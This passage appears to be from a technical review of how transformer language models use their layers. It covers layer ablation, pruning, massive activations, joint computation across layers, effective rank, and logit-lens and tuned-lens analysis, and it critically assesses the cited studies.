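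The state can still carry information about the current token after the crossover, even though the readout no longer returns it. In Li and Subramani's experiments, linear probes recovered most lemmas from the last layer of the same model.

Lys and colleagues also tried to make the shift easier. In models with 150 million parameters, they shrank the old state before adding the update, at a layer selected during training. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four test sets. Shrinking the old state also makes the update relatively larger, so the improvement could come from countering norm growth rather than removing the current token.

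### A few very large coordinates

Some of the similarity between layers comes from a few coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the values at these coordinates are far larger than the rest and stay almost constant through most of the model. In Llama 2 7B, the large values appear at layer 2, remain nearly unchanged until layer 30 and then shrink.

Suppose one coordinate of a state is 200 and all the others together have a norm of 50. If a layer replaced those others with a vector of the same norm at right angles to the old one, the cosine between the states before and after the layer would still be $200^2/(200^2 + 50^2) = 0.94$, an angle of 20°. Without the large coordinate, the angle would be 90°.

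The same coordinates may contribute to the renewed activity in the last few layers. An update that removes a coordinate of 200 must have a norm of at least 200, so its relative norm will be large even if it does nothing else, and its cosine with the state will tend to be negative. Recomputing both measures without the largest coordinates would show how much of the late rise comes from removing them.

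Massive activations occur mainly at particular tokens, especially the first. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared words by averaging the states of their tokens, and initially got a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair, including random ones. A single early token dominated every average, and excluding the first position fixed the problem. The first token may also behave unusually across layers. Liu and colleagues found that the states of about 0.4% of tokens hardly changed direction in the middle layers, and the ones they inspected were the first tokens of documents.

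Other coordinates are large on average over all tokens. *LastOPD* (2026) measured five models and found that the largest coordinate was 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. If a state had 4,096 coordinates and all but the largest were at the median size, the largest would account for 20% of the squared norm at 32 times the median and 63% at 83 times.

Such coordinates affect cosine and CKA differently. CKA subtracts each coordinate's mean, so a coordinate with the same large value for every token has no effect on it. A coordinate that is large for only some tokens still counts and can dominate the variance. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) examined deep image networks in which long runs of layers had very high CKA with one another, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variance in those layers. As that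 direction's share approaches 100%, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first principal components, and the other components stop affecting it.

A sensible precaution is to report every similarity measure with and without the top 1% of coordinates, as *LastOPD* did for CKA, and to leave out the first token. If the deep layers look alike only when those coordinates are included, those few coordinates are responsible for the apparent stagnation. The full measure is still useful because the next layer normalises the whole state, so a very large coordinate shrinks everything else that the layer receives.

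### Which part of an update affects the output

An update's length is a poor guide to its effect, so it helps to know which part of the update matters. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) divides each update into a part predictable from the token's own state and a remainder. For a given state, the method finds the 64 most similar states at the same layer and fits a simple map from those states to their successors in the next layer. Applying the map to the original state gives the predictable part, and the remainder is the difference between that result and the actual next state.

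The predictable part pointed in almost the same direction as the full update, but the remainder was more than 60° from the predictable part for many tokens. Yoo then replaced the actual state with the predicted one and ran the rest of the model. The output probabilities changed more when the prediction error was larger. The average rank correlation between the prediction error and the change in output probabilities was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a smaller transformer.

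Yoo concludes that functionally important computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlation doesn't establish this, because we would expect a worse approximation to disturb the output more wherever its errors lay. A stronger test would compare the remainder with random errors of the same length, as Xu did when altering the last state along particular directions. If leaving out the remainder changed the output more than the random errors did, the remainder would matter more than its length suggests.

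The division also depends on the map. Yoo notes that a more flexible map can absorb some of the remainder, which may contain information from other tokens and nonlinear processing of the token itself. The largest model in the study has 1.4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the late updates of a model like Llama 3.1 70B would divide the same way.

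## Removing layers to see what depends on them

Researchers can test directly whether anything depends on a layer's update by removing the update and measuring what changes downstream, which is called ablation. The size of the update isn't enough to tell. The meaning of a small effect depends on which tokens lose the update and where the researcher measures the change.

### Skipping a layer and letting the change spread

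Csordás and colleagues ran every prompt through Llama 3.1 70B twice. On the first run they recorded each layer's update $u_l$. On the second they skipped one layer, $s$, so that the state passed through it unchanged, and let all the later layers run on the altered state. If $\bar{u}_l$ is the update of a later layer $l$ on the second run, the effect of the skip is

$$e_{s,l} = \frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

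A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some late layers may matter only rarely. They also recorded how much the output probabilities changed.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the updates of later layers, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Both can happen because every update also reaches the readout directly through the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but largely independent work on the current prediction. The effect on later layers was measured at the most affected token and was small even there, which strengthens the case for independence.

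Norm growth may partly explain why skipping an early layer affects later layers more than skipping a late one does. Late updates are shorter relative to the state, so skipping one changes the next layer's input less. Skipping an early layer could therefore have a larger effect even if later layers don't use what it added and only react to an unusual input. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the skipped update would show how much of the effect comes from size alone.

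When a layer's update is removed, a later layer can respond to the removal itself or to the changes it causes in the layers between. To isolate the direct effect, Csordás and colleagues removed the update from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the change on to other layers. Only a few scattered pairs of layers showed strong links, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. Some pairs connect earlier tokens to later ones, much as induction heads do. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

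### Skipping a layer only for earlier tokens

Later tokens may also use what a layer adds at one token. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer for tokens up to a random position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so any effect must come from later tokens attending to the altered states.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers, apart from a few near the top, had hardly any effect on the computation at later tokens. The second half also affected later predictions much less than the first half did. The 8B and 405B versions behaved the same way. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and again found much weaker effects in the second half. *From Words to Amino Acids*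 (2026) extends the finding to protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. However, the protein models that don't generate their sequences in order also had a region of early layers with little effect.

Some decline with depth is inevitable. The last layer's update at an earlier token can't reach any other token because no layer follows it, so its effect in this test is exactly zero. But a layer halfway up an 80-layer model has about 40 layers above it that could use its update, so the lack of later layers doesn't explain a sharp drop at the middle.

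Qwen 3 32B is an exception to the usual division into halves. Its early layers seem to make little use of what other early layers computed at earlier tokens. Information begins to move between tokens at around layer 40, where a single layer brings in most of the information from earlier tokens.

The test also keeps the text fixed, which excludes the most obvious way for late layers to influence what follows. When a model generates text, its late layers help choose the next token, which then becomes part of the input. Late layers may therefore have more than a little influence on the rest of the text, even though the test shows that later tokens make little use of the states those layers produce.

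### Replacing one token's state with an average

Another intervention, which Csordás and colleagues call residual erasure, tests how deep into the model a particular token's state still affects the answer. They replaced that token's state at one layer with the layer's average state across many maths problems and positions. They left the other tokens' states at that layer unchanged, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed. They repeated this for every token and layer.

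In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and erasing them after that had little effect. The numbers for later steps didn't stay important for longer, as they should have if the model solved the problem step by step through its layers. The 70B version showed the same pattern. The results for a question that combines two facts were less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, though apparently the same number for every step.

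If erasing a token's state has little effect, the other tokens' states already contain the information from it that the prediction depends on. A linear probe might still read that information from the state before erasure. The late layers may still contribute to the computation at the token where the model gives its answer, so a small effect doesn't show that they are inactive. The test also can't show when computation at that final token is complete, because erasing its state would damage the prediction at any depth.

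Replacing a state with the average disrupts the model less than replacing it with zeros, because the average keeps the coordinates that are large for every token. But no real text produces the average state either, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

### Compensation and unfamiliar inputs

An ablation may have little effect on the output because other parts of the model compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for factual recall, where another layer compensates after one attention layer is removed. Dropout encourages such redundancy, but the effect also occurred in models trained without it.

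Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models and found that the rest of the model often compensates, but imperfectly. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. One mechanism is the final normalisation. Suppose the last state is $(4, 4)$, the first coordinate favours the correct token, and one head supplied 1 of that coordinate's 4 units. Dividing by the state's length of 5.66 gives a score of 0.71, of which the head's share is 0.18. Without the head, the state is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5 and the score is 0.60. The score falls by only 0.11, so normalisation has hidden about 40% of the head's contribution.

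Compensation by later layers is less likely to hide an effect in $e_{s,l}$ than in the output, because a later layer can only compensate by changing its update, and $e_{s,l}$ counts any such change as an effect. Compensation therefore probably doesn't explain why late layers appear to influence one another only weakly.

A large effect, by contrast, can overstate how much the removed layer contributes. If layer 5 is removed, layer 6 receives the output of layer 4, which never happened during training, and it may respond badly even if layer 5 did nothing that the task requires. The first layer is the clearest case. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting the first layer did serious harm, while deleting any other single layer raised perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) almost imperceptibly.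 Removing the first layer gives every later layer inputs unlike any it received in training, so the damage isn't a fair measure of how much the first layer computes.

### Removing and reordering blocks of layers

Much of the evidence that deep layers are dispensable comes from 2024, when several groups deleted or rearranged layers in trained models. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this procedure:

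1. Choose how many consecutive layers to remove, $n$.
2. For every possible block of $n$ layers, measure the angular distance between the state that enters the block and the state that leaves it.
3. Remove the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side.
4. Optionally, "heal" the model by briefly training a small number of added weights on ordinary text.

The experiments covered models with 32 to 80 layers. With healing, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then dropped to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% of layers removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

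The flat stretch makes the layers look less useful than they were. A multiple-choice score changes only when a different option ranks first, so it can miss a gradual loss. After healing, the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, with no threshold. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy also fell immediately on the school maths problems in GSM8K and on the common-sense test HellaSwag.

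Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge while the deeper ones support reasoning. To check whether answer length explained the results instead, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. This is decent evidence against the length explanation, but even before pruning the model got only about 43% right in this format, compared with 69% without written reasoning. HellaSwag also doesn't fit the proposed division well, because choosing a plausible ending for a story takes less step-by-step reasoning than solving a maths problem.

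Healing makes the results more useful for pruning but makes it harder to tell what a removed layer did. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, accuracy collapsed quickly without healing. With healing, this simple method did about as well as using similarity to choose which block of layers to remove. Much of the initial damage therefore came from the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, but the remaining layers may also have learned to take over some of the lost work.

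In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but disturbing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that neighbouring layers can often work in either order.

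From these results and others, Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages:

- **Detokenization:** the first layers combine fragments into words and names, using attention to nearby tokens.
- **Feature engineering:** the layers up to about the middle build features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
- **Prediction ensembling:** many MLP units in the second half each raise the scores of particular tokens. The share of such units peaks at about 85% depth.
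- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers contain the most units that suppress tokens, and adjust the final probabilities.

The ensembling stage could explain why late layers might matter for the output but not for one another. If many units each contribute to the prediction of the next token, removing a few changes the total without removing input that the others need. Lad and colleagues support this with the finding that probes on groups of these units predicted whether a word would end in "-ing" better than probes on single units. This is weak evidence, because a probe with more inputs would usually do better anyway. They also warn that the stages overlap and that averages may hide different behaviour for particular kinds of token.

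Layers that can be removed with little damage aren't necessarily copies of each other. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B. Running them in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something useful out of order. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did more damage than any other change, including skipping them. Repeating one layer may push the state far outside its normal range, which would exaggerate the difference. But the result also fits the averaging account from the previous section, since a repeated layer would make the same error every time.

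Mathematics was again the main exception when Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the maths benchmark GSM8K, where it collapsed. Solving maths problems seems to require running the layers in a particular order, so these problems are a natural place to look for computation that builds up from layer to layer.

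### Whether harder problems use more layers

If layers build on one another's results, a problem with more steps should use more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of layer $l$ on computation at later tokens. The score has the same form as the expected layer that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT, and it rises if the effects move to deeper layers.

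The score did not grow with difficulty on MATH, a set of problems graded by level, or with the number of facts the model must combine to answer a question in MQuAKE. Csordás and colleagues used 20 examples per level, so they could easily have missed a small trend. More fundamentally, the score only counts effects on later tokens, so it would miss any extra computation in late layers that a harder problem needed at the token that gives the answer.

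Hu and colleagues used a different marker, the depth at which the update cosine turns from negative to positive. They conclude that its relative depth is stable across model sizes, reasoning training and task difficulty. "Stable" overstates the result, since the marker ranged from 43% to 73% relative depth among the four base models on GSM8K. The three tasks were common-sense endings, school maths and competition maths, which differ in much more than difficulty. Another marker, based on where the readout's early predictions approach the final one, fell at layer 1 for one model on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable.

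*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) presents a more controlled test. The model reads a short story about a family and has to name the relationship between two people. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories chain together 2 to 10 relationships, and the answer is always a single token, so the model has to compute it in one pass through the layers.

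They first applied the readout at every layer (the logit lens). In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same depth for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Phi model, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories.

They then tested where information moves between tokens by patching states from one run into another. For example, they changed "brother" to "father" in a story, which changed the model's answer, then ran the altered story again with the original state restored at one token and one layer. If restoring the changed word's state at layer 10 brings back the original answer, some of the information needed for the answer has not yet moved from that word to other tokens. If restoring the final token's state at layer 25 brings it back, the information has already reached the final token. In longer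 stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer.

This is limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth to the problem. Longer chains also make longer texts, so the earlier movement of information might reflect length instead of the number of steps. The story generator can add irrelevant facts, which Curth and colleagues left out. Using such facts to pad a two-step story to the length of a ten-step one would separate the two explanations. Many of the pretrained models were also poor at the task, and the patching experiments included wrong answers, so the information may have moved without the model combining it correctly.

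The results were clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to harder stories emerged at deeper layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains, but answers emerged at similar depths for every chain length. With both methods, patching showed that the models spread the exchange of information over more layers for longer chains.

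Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, which used deeper layers for later steps of a problem. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic mostly failed to produce this pattern. They inspected only a few examples by hand. Still, both studies suggest that a transformer can learn to use more depth for harder problems, and that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage this.

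### A larger model as a stretched smaller one

A larger model might use its extra layers for computations that a smaller one has too few layers to perform. Csordás and colleagues looked for such computations with the linear maps mentioned in the previous section. They trained 1,344 maps between two Qwen 2.5 models, one for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and measured each map's prediction error relative to the length of the larger model's state.

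Csordás and colleagues take the match between layers at equal relative depth to mean that the larger model does the same kind of computation as the smaller one in smaller steps. If it had added new computations at the end, its upper layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

Like the similarity measures, the relative error can miss a small component that determines the answer, and new computations might lie in such components. The pattern also shows only which layers match best, so the errors could still be substantial at every layer.

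Csordás and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the second half of these models refines the probabilities of the current prediction and does not build further on earlier intermediate results. They regard this as wasteful because most applications depend only on the few most likely tokens. Their evidence supports the conclusion about refinement better than the claim that it is wasteful. Training rewards accurate probabilities for every token, and in their analysis of 132 base models, deeper models scored better even after accounting for width.

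The paper limits its claims to the Llama and Qwen models tested, and most of the interventions used only ten maths problems. It also doesn't explain how the models solve multi-step problems if they don't use deeper layers for later steps.

### Computation that layers produce only together

Skipping one layer doesn't separate what it contributes alone from what it contributes in combination with others. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the joint part. For two layers $i$ and $j$, with $i$ first, their formula is

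$$U = F(i,j) - F(i) - F(j) + F(\text{none})$$

where $F(i,j)$ is the state after both layers, $F(i)$ and $F(j)$ are the states after only one of them, and $F(\text{none})$ is the state before either.

Suppose the state is a single number, 2. Layer $i$ adds 3, and layer $j$ adds half of whatever it receives. Then $F(\text{none}) = 2$, $F(i) = 5$, $F(j) = 3$ and $F(i,j) = 5 + 2.5 = 7.5$, so

$$U = 7.5 - 5 - 3 + 2 = 1.5$$

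This is how much layer $i$ changed layer $j$'s update, from 1 to 2.5. If layer $j$ always added 1, $F(i,j)$ would be 6 and $U$ would be 0.

For a larger group $T$, the formula alternately adds and subtracts the results for every subset $S$:

$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} F(S)$$

This removes everything that smaller groups can explain. A group of six layers requires 64 partial runs. Kim and Lim divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the last layer's update when all the other layers in the group are present. In the example, this ratio is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. It can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage of the update.

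They measured this for groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, at several points in training. These are the values for Pythia-410M, averaged over all groups of each size:

| Layers in the group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After training | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The joint component grew in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, whose training was followed in detail, it began to grow clearly only after about 2 billion tokens of text. So coordination between layers develops during training, and having many layers doesn't guarantee it.

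For large groups, training may raise the value partly by making layers more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, even where the intact model doesn't rely on a computation that spans the whole group. For six layers, the formula combines 32 versions of the last layer's update, and 31 of them are responses to inputs produced with at least one earlier layer removed. If each version deviated independently by 17% of the normal update's length, the deviations alone would add up to $0.17 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 0.96$.

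To test whether the joint component matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the state just after the group's last layer and let the rest of the model run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. For six-layer groups in Pythia-410M, subtracting the joint component multiplied perplexity by 19.8, while subtracting the random vector multiplied it by 9.4. The joint component had the larger effect in all 35 cases, but the margin varied widely. The factors were 809 and 2.0 for three-layer groups in Pythia-6.9B, and 1.1 and 1.04 for four-layer groups in Amber-7B.

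The consistency is impressive, even though five of the seven models belong to the same family. The result shows that the direction of the joint component matters as well as its length. But a random vector is a weak control, since most of it probably lies in directions that the later layers hardly use. Subtracting the joint component of a different token would be a stricter test, because that vector would be typical for the layer but have the wrong content.

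These results are compatible with the weak dependence among late layers in Llama. In Pythia-410M, the coordination became concentrated between the first few layers and the middle. Removing layers 5 to 8, the most coordinated block of four, raised perplexity from 35 to about 16,000, while removing layers 18 to 21, the least coordinated, raised it to 156. A model can therefore have early layers that depend heavily on one another and late layers that are mostly independent. The location varies between models, and in Amber-7B the most coordinated blocks were near the top. Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers, so links between distant ones could be stronger or weaker than these figures suggest.

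Kim and Lim's removal experiments also show a risk in pruning by similarity. Pairs of layers with high CKA tended to have weak coordination in all seven models, and in the Pythia models, removing blocks with high CKA usually did relatively little damage. But in Amber-7B, removing the two-layer block with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one with the lowest raised it to 26.9. A 32-layer model has only 29 blocks of four consecutive layers, so anyone who wants to remove one can try them all and measure the damage on the task that matters.

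## Measuring what a layer holds and what the readout can see

Skipping a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the output probabilities, so the prediction uses at least some of what late layers write. This doesn't measure how much information those layers encode (capacity) or how much of it the readout uses (accessibility). Measuring both requires two separate metrics, because a capacity metric must be independent of the output and an accessibility metric must depend on it.

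### The covariance spectrum and effective rank

The usual starting point for capacity is how the states at a layer vary. Put $n$ token states in the rows of a matrix and subtract each column's mean to get $X$. The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X, \qquad C q_i = \lambda_i q_i$$

Each eigenvector $q_i$ is a direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the states along it. The eigenvalues in descending order form the covariance spectrum. The participation ratio reduces the spectrum to one number, the effective rank:

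$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If 50 directions share the variance equally, $R$ is 50. If one direction has all of it, $R$ is 1.

A single large eigenvalue can bring the effective rank close to 1 even when several other directions carry variance. With eigenvalues 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is $104^2/10{,}004 = 1.08$. Without the largest, it is $4^2/4 = 4$. Very large coordinates can have this effect in real models, so it helps to report the effective rank with and without the top few directions, or to plot the spectrum.

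Papers also use the name for other quantities, so numbers from two papers are comparable only if the definitions match. One version takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, which gives 1.24 here. Another counts the values above some fraction of the largest, which gives 1 with a cut-off of 5% and 5 with a cut-off of 0.5%.

The measured effective rank also depends on sample size. If the true variance is equal in all $d$ directions, $n$ independent states give an effective rank of about $nd/(n+d)$. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 800 with 1,000 states and 3,700 with 40,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar states, so real text requires more states than this formula implies.

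### Variance is not usable information

Suppose one direction contains only noise with a variance of 100, while another is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. The second direction has about 1% of the variance, but a linear probe could classify every review from it. Similarly, a representation with a single coordinate has an effective rank of 1, but it holds about 10 bits if that coordinate takes a different value for each of 1,000 equally common words.

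If we reassigned the states to texts at random, the spectrum would stay the same, but no probe could learn anything from them. The spectrum describes how widely the states spread, and we need labels to connect that spread to the text. I would therefore use effective rank to supplement probes, mainly to detect a layer whose states have collapsed into a few directions.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of quality. Training choices such as batch size can affect a model's performance, but they barely changed the effective rank of its final-layer states. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix tended to track performance more closely, though a high value didn't guarantee a good model.

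### How the spectrum changes with depth

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) estimated a linear map from each layer's input to its output in four models, and counted the singular values above a fraction of the largest. A map's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. In GPT-2, whose states have 768 coordinates, the count was 740 at layer 1 and 323 at layer 3, then rose at every layer to 756 at layer 11. Llama 3.2 1B and a distilled DeepSeek model showed milder compression, and in the encoder RoBERTa the count stayed high throughout.

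Fu and colleagues infer that decoders compress information in the middle and expand it again for the output. The problem from the previous example doesn't explain the drop in effective rank in GPT-2, because the largest singular value was only about 5 times the mean at layer 3, compared with 10 to 21 times in earlier layers. But the drop depends on the linear approximation. When they repeated the analysis with non-linear features of the states, the effective rank stayed high at every depth. They also took the states before the residual connection, so the residual stream may carry forward whatever the estimated map leaves out.

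The recovery in the late layers is weak evidence for or against stagnation. If a layer returned its input unchanged, its map would be the identity matrix, with all 768 singular values equal to 1 and the highest possible effective rank. Judging stagnation therefore requires both the spectrum of a layer's map and a measure of how far the map is from the identity.

### The logit lens

Accessibility brings in the readout. The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the readout to a state from the middle of the model as if that state were the last one:

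$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The last state is $h_l$ plus all the remaining updates, $h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} u_k$, so the lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. It works well near the last layer, where few updates remain, and it is exact at $h_L$. In early layers it often returns meaningless tokens.

The logit lens can give a meaningless result because the information is absent, or because the state encodes it in directions that later layers have yet to convert into ones the readout uses. The second case occurs in the two-token model from the introduction. There, the logit lens gives token A a probability of 67% in both classes, because the second coordinate doesn't affect the readout until the added layer copies it into the first.

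### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for such differences in encoding by training a translator at each layer. Their tuned lens is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to bring this distribution close to the model's own final prediction, so it needs no labels. The vector can supply the average of the missing updates, and the matrix can move information from one direction to another. In the two-token model, if $A_l$ just adds 1.41 times the second coordinate to the first, the lens gives token A the same probabilities as the full model, 76% in one class and 38% in the other.

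If the tuned lens succeeds where the logit lens fails, the state contains something that predicts the output linearly. But as with any probe, the model may not use what the lens finds. Suppose the topic of a text is readable at layer 10, and the model looks up a name from an earlier token at layer 30. If the topic and the name tend to occur together, the tuned lens can predict the name at layer 10, before the model has retrieved it.

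Failure can also have several causes. The information may be in a non-linear form, or it may still be in another token's state. It may also have no bearing on the next token, in which case training does not favour preserving it. A trained translator therefore only partly distinguishes missing information from information that is encoded differently. One quick check is to train $b_l$ alone and keep $A_l$ as the identity. If that works almost as well, most of the improvement comes from a constant offset, and changing directions adds little.

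### Where agreement with the final prediction begins

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's prediction with the final one. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and the overlap between the two sets of five most likely tokens. By both measures, the layers' predictions began to move closer to the final one near the middle of the model, at about the depth where the update cosine turns positive and skipping a layer stops affecting later tokens.

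Some rise in agreement between the lens's prediction and the final one is inevitable, because the lens is exact at the last layer, so the informative part is where the rise begins. From the middle layers onwards, updates that are small relative to the state keep bringing the two predictions closer. Late layers therefore can't be writing only in directions that have no effect on the readout, although this doesn't show what share of each update affects it.

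The result fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that the second half refines the prediction. But it doesn't show that the first half contains no prediction, since the logit lens might miss it. If a tuned lens on the same prompts agreed with the output much earlier, some of the later improvement would come from converting information the model already had.

Agreement is also a better measure here than confidence, because a lens can make confident predictions that differ from the model's. Fu and colleagues found that the entropy of both lenses fell with depth in all four of their models, meaning the predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens.

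### Projecting states onto the readout's directions

A lens gives one prediction per state. To find out how much of a layer's overall variation lies where the readout is sensitive, we can compare the covariance with the unembedding matrix. Following Xu's treatment of the final normalisation, the procedure is:

1. Multiply each column of $W_U$ by the learned gain of the final normalisation, then subtract the average row, since a change shared by every logit has no effect. Call the result $W$. With LayerNorm, also leave out the direction that it removes by subtracting the mean.
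2. Compute the singular value decomposition, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i a_i v_i^\top$. Moving the normalised state by 1 along the singular direction $v_i$ moves the logits by $\sigma_i$ in total length.
3. Keep the $k$ directions with the largest $\sigma_i$, out of $d$.
4. Normalise the states, compute their covariance $C$ and find the share of variance in those directions:

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i^\top C\, v_i}{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

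The trace $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ is the total variance. A random $k$-dimensional subspace contains an expected share $k/d$ of it, however unevenly the states vary across directions. With 205 of 4,096 directions, the expected share is 5%, so a share of 12% would be 2.4 times that expected by chance.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, even a small excess over a random subspace can be statistically significant. A random subspace with 5% of the dimensions holds 5% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point even if all the variance lies in a single direction. A share of 6.5% would then be three standard deviations above chance. This is decent evidence that the alignment isn't accidental, but it doesn't show whether the alignment helps the model predict tokens.

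Xu sorted the readout's directions by singular value, divided them into twenty bands of 5% each, and measured the variance in each band of the states shortly before the final one. Across ten models, the band with the largest singular values had 1.3 to 3.4 times its expected share of the variance, and the band with the smallest had 1.5 to 6.6 times. Reporting all twenty bands is useful because the top band alone would reveal the excess variance in the directions the readout is most sensitive to, but not the excess in those it is least sensitive to.

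The procedure also measures only the information that the readout can access directly. Later layers may convert information from directions outside the chosen subspace into directions inside it. Replacing $W$ with $WA_l$, where $A_l$ is the tuned lens's matrix for layer $l$, would allow for a linear conversion and give each layer its own set of directions. This would have the same problems as the tuned lens, including that $A_l$ may use information that the model doesn't. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) also uses learned lenses to study the geometry of predictive information across layers.

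### Why the largest singular values are a poor guide

The main objection is to step 3, where the largest singular values determine which directions count as relevant to the output. *Capacity without Access* relies on similar spectral and projection measures, so the objection also matters for its conclusions.

Return to the sentence "She poured the milk into the", and suppose there are only four tokens. The unembedding rows are $(10, 1)$ for "cup", $(10, -1)$ for "glass" and $(-10, 0)$ for each of two tokens that make no sense there. The singular values are 20 for the first coordinate and 1.41 for the second. If the normalised state is $(1, 0)$, "cup" and "glass" get 50% each. Two changes of equal length have very different effects:

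| Change to the state | Change in the logits of "cup", "glass" and the other two | Squared distance | New probability of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 in the first coordinate | +5, +5, −5, −5 | 100 | 50% |
| +0.5 in the second coordinate | +0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 73% |

The first change moves the logits much further, but it raises "cup" and "glass" together. The second barely moves the logits, yet it changes which of the two words is more likely. A one-dimensional subspace chosen by singular value would keep the first coordinate, which accounts for 99.5% of the squared singular values but does not distinguish the two words.

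Xu expresses the difference with two sums over pairs of tokens. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, then

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

$D$ is the squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift they all share, and $F$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. $D$ gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens almost every pair is irrelevant to the sentence. $F$ gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. For the first change in the table, $D$ is 100 and $F$ is almost zero. For the second, $D$ is 0.5 but $F$ is 0.125.

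### How large the effect is in real models

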